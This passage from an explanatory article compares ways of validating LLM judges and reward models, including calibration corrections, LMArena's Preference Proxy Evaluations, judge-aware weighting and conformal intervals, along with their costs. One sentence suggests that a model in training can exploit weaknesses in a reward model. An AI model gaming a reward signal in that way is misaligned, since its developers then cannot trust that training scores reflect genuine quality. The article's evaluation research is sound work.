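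Subtracting the judge's average error also requires a calibration set that resembles the test set. If people preferred the tested model in only 25% of the calibration comparisons, the judge would report 45%, which is 20 points too high. Subtracting 20 points from the test result of 60% gives 40%, but the true win rate is 50%. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 50% if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

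### Accuracy and correlation as predictors of training results

Gao and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on single pairs poorly predicted how well it ranks models. Arena's organisers found that rank correlation poorly predicted whether a model improves when developers train it on the judge's preferences.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a 2024 dataset of 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 models. It also contains 81,760 answers to questions with checkable solutions. LMArena used it to assess nine reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones.

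Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model chose among them. The organisers then trained nine copies of Llama, each on one reward model's choices, and put them on the Arena. Visitors cast 12,190 votes on these and three unmodified Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B without this training scored 1,178.

The table compares each reward model's agreement with votes on hard prompts with the Arena score of the copy trained on its choices.

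| Reward model | Accuracy on single pairs | Spearman correlation | Arena score of trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 93.2% | 1,216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 90.5% | 1,209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 76.1% | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 69.0% | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 89.2% | 1,189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 88.1% | 1,176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 95.5% | 1,173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 76.4% | 1,173 |
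| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 86.0% | 1,172 |

Skywork 27B ranked the 20 models most like the voters did, yet the copy of Llama trained on its choices scored no better than ordinary Llama. Across the nine rows, the Pearson correlation with the final Arena score is about 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for Spearman correlation. LMArena likewise reports that accuracy was the best predictor and that Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. Accuracy in a reward model's worst prompt category predicted the result even better, with a correlation of 0.80, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model.

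A likely reason is that training depends on choosing among one model's answers to the same prompt. Knowing which of two different models is usually better doesn't help with that choice. The organisers therefore suggest measuring accuracy for judges used in training and rank correlation for judges used to rank models.

Nine reward models are too few to establish the size of the effect. The 95% interval for the 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The organisers also trained only on reward models' choices, so nobody has shown that the result holds for LLM judges.

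The dataset also shows that a simple baseline can match or beat model judges on some validation measures. NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably picks the longer answer, agreed with the voters on 59.8% of the hard prompts, more often than three of the nine reward models. It separated 76.3% of model pairs, the same share as GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's instructions. Spearman correlation did distinguish the two, at 34% for the baseline and 93% for GPT-4o.

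### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, combine several judges and estimate their reliability without human labels. They add one number for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model. If s_i and s_j are the strengths of two language models, then:

P(judge k prefers model i) = logistic[ γ_k · (s_i − s_j) ]

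A judge with a large γ reliably picks the stronger of two models even when their strengths are close, and one with a γ near zero picks almost at random. The program estimates every s and γ together from the verdicts. In one pool of eight judges, γ was 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.05 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. If two models' strengths differed by 0.5, Kimi would pick the stronger one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51% of the time.

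The researchers had ten judges compare 20 early Arena models. Weighting the judges instead of counting them equally raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and reduced the sum of squared rank differences from 40 to 6. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The paper presents this as a correction, but GPT-4's score of 0.728 was practically tied with Claude v1's 0.725.

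In another experiment, with six weaker and two stronger judges, the weights raised the Spearman correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference ranking came from the weighted method itself, applied to the full data, so the comparison favours that method.

The main weakness is that γ measures how consistently a judge follows the ranking that the judges jointly produce. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that γ doesn't measure correctness and that their model leaves out biases the judges share. If nine of ten judges reward length, the estimated strengths will partly reflect length, and the one judge that ignores it may look unreliable and lose influence. The method can remove noise from a panel, but detecting a mistake that most of the panel makes requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

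### Intervals based on past errors

Kargi and Salinas use human votes on other models to estimate how far a judge-based Arena score is likely to be from the score voters would give. They tested eight open-weight judges on about 25,000 battles each, covering 55 models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders. The average difference is s.
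2. The program converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−βs)), and chooses β to fit human votes on models other than the one it is testing.
3. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities instead of to wins and losses.
4. For a calibration group of models that already have human scores, it divides each error in the judge-based score by that score's standard error.
5. It takes a high value from the sorted results and multiplies it by the new model's standard error to get the margin of error.

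This use of past errors is called conformal prediction. With 27 calibration models and a 90% interval, the program takes the 26th smallest result. If that result is 3 and the new model's standard error is 12 points, the margin is 36 points either way.

Using probabilities instead of plain wins and losses cut the average error in the judge-based scores from 46 points to 18. With plain wins and losses, a slight preference for one answer counted as much as an overwhelming one, and the scores were mostly too high for strong models and too low for weak ones.

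This improvement barely changed the rank correlation. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average error fell from 63 points to 17, while the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.943 to 0.946. A developer can't use the correlation to learn how large a model's lead is.

The median width of the 90% intervals fell from 132–261 points to 74–143, depending on the judge. Even the smallest median is more than twice the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on the Arena in November 2026. Intervals this wide are enough to place a new model in a broad tier but not to rank the leading models.

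The intervals also depend on the new model resembling the calibration models. When the researchers applied the old margins to a newer set of Arena data, the intervals contained the human score only 71% of the time instead of 90%. Recalculating the margins with human scores from the newer set raised this to 94%. In a separate test, intervals calibrated only on earlier models contained the human score for 93% of the models that appeared later in the same dataset.

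### What human labels leave open

All of these methods except judge-aware ranking treat some group's choices as the truth. If the labels are Arena votes, a corrected win rate describes the preferences of Arena visitors, including their mistakes. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, relabelled 200 comparisons themselves and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their best judges reached 0.17 on English Arena battles. Much of what counts as judge error in a calibration set may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

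Error rates can also change when a new model writes differently from the ones in the calibration set. Suppose the judge in the first example favors long answers, and a new model's long answers lower q₀ from 0.70 to 0.60. If the model's true win rate is 50%, the judge gives it 65%, and correcting with the old rates gives 58%. The confidence interval would not account for this error. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, but that leaves fewer human labels for each estimate and requires knowing in advance which feature matters.

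The answer people prefer may also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given Arena-Hard's instructions, was one of the most accurate single judges of human preference in LMArena's data, with 67% accuracy on hard prompts. On questions whose answers can be checked, it picked the correct answer 86% of the time in mathematics but only 54% on a set of programming problems.

If a judge rejects a persuasive but false answer that voters liked, this counts as a judge error in the calibration set, and the correction restores the false answer's win. A company that needs correct tax advice should have fact-checkers label its calibration set. The same formula then gives the rate at which experts prefer a model's answers, which will no longer match the Arena.

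### The cost of each check

A correlation with a public leaderboard needs no new human labels. Lushtaku and colleagues list prices of $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts, so 1,000 verdicts on each of 20 models would cost about $5 to $83, plus the cost of generating the answers.

Human labels cost far more. The Berkeley students who checked Arena votes took three to five minutes per battle, so 200 careful labels would take 10 to 17 hours. Separate calibration sets of that size for 20 models would take 200 to 330 hours, or $6,000 to $10,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Conformal intervals need no human labels for the new model, but someone must keep collecting human scores for recent models to recalibrate the intervals. Judge-aware ranking needs only more verdicts from several judges.

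Published Arena votes are an inexpensive compromise for choosing a judge. Lushtaku and colleagues ran each judge on English battles from 20 models, using 100 instructions. For Gemma 4 31B, kappa was 0.17 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.20) and the Spearman correlation was 0.72 (interval 0.36 to 0.91). Kappa uses every verdict, while the correlation is calculated from only 20 models, so agreement on single answers distinguishes judges more clearly with the same data. But the published votes cover older models, and higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

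A developer comparing only two checkpoints could skip the judge and rely on human votes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% preference takes about 617 votes that pick a winner. At three to five minutes per vote, that is 31 to 51 hours of work, or about $900 to $1,500 at the same wage.
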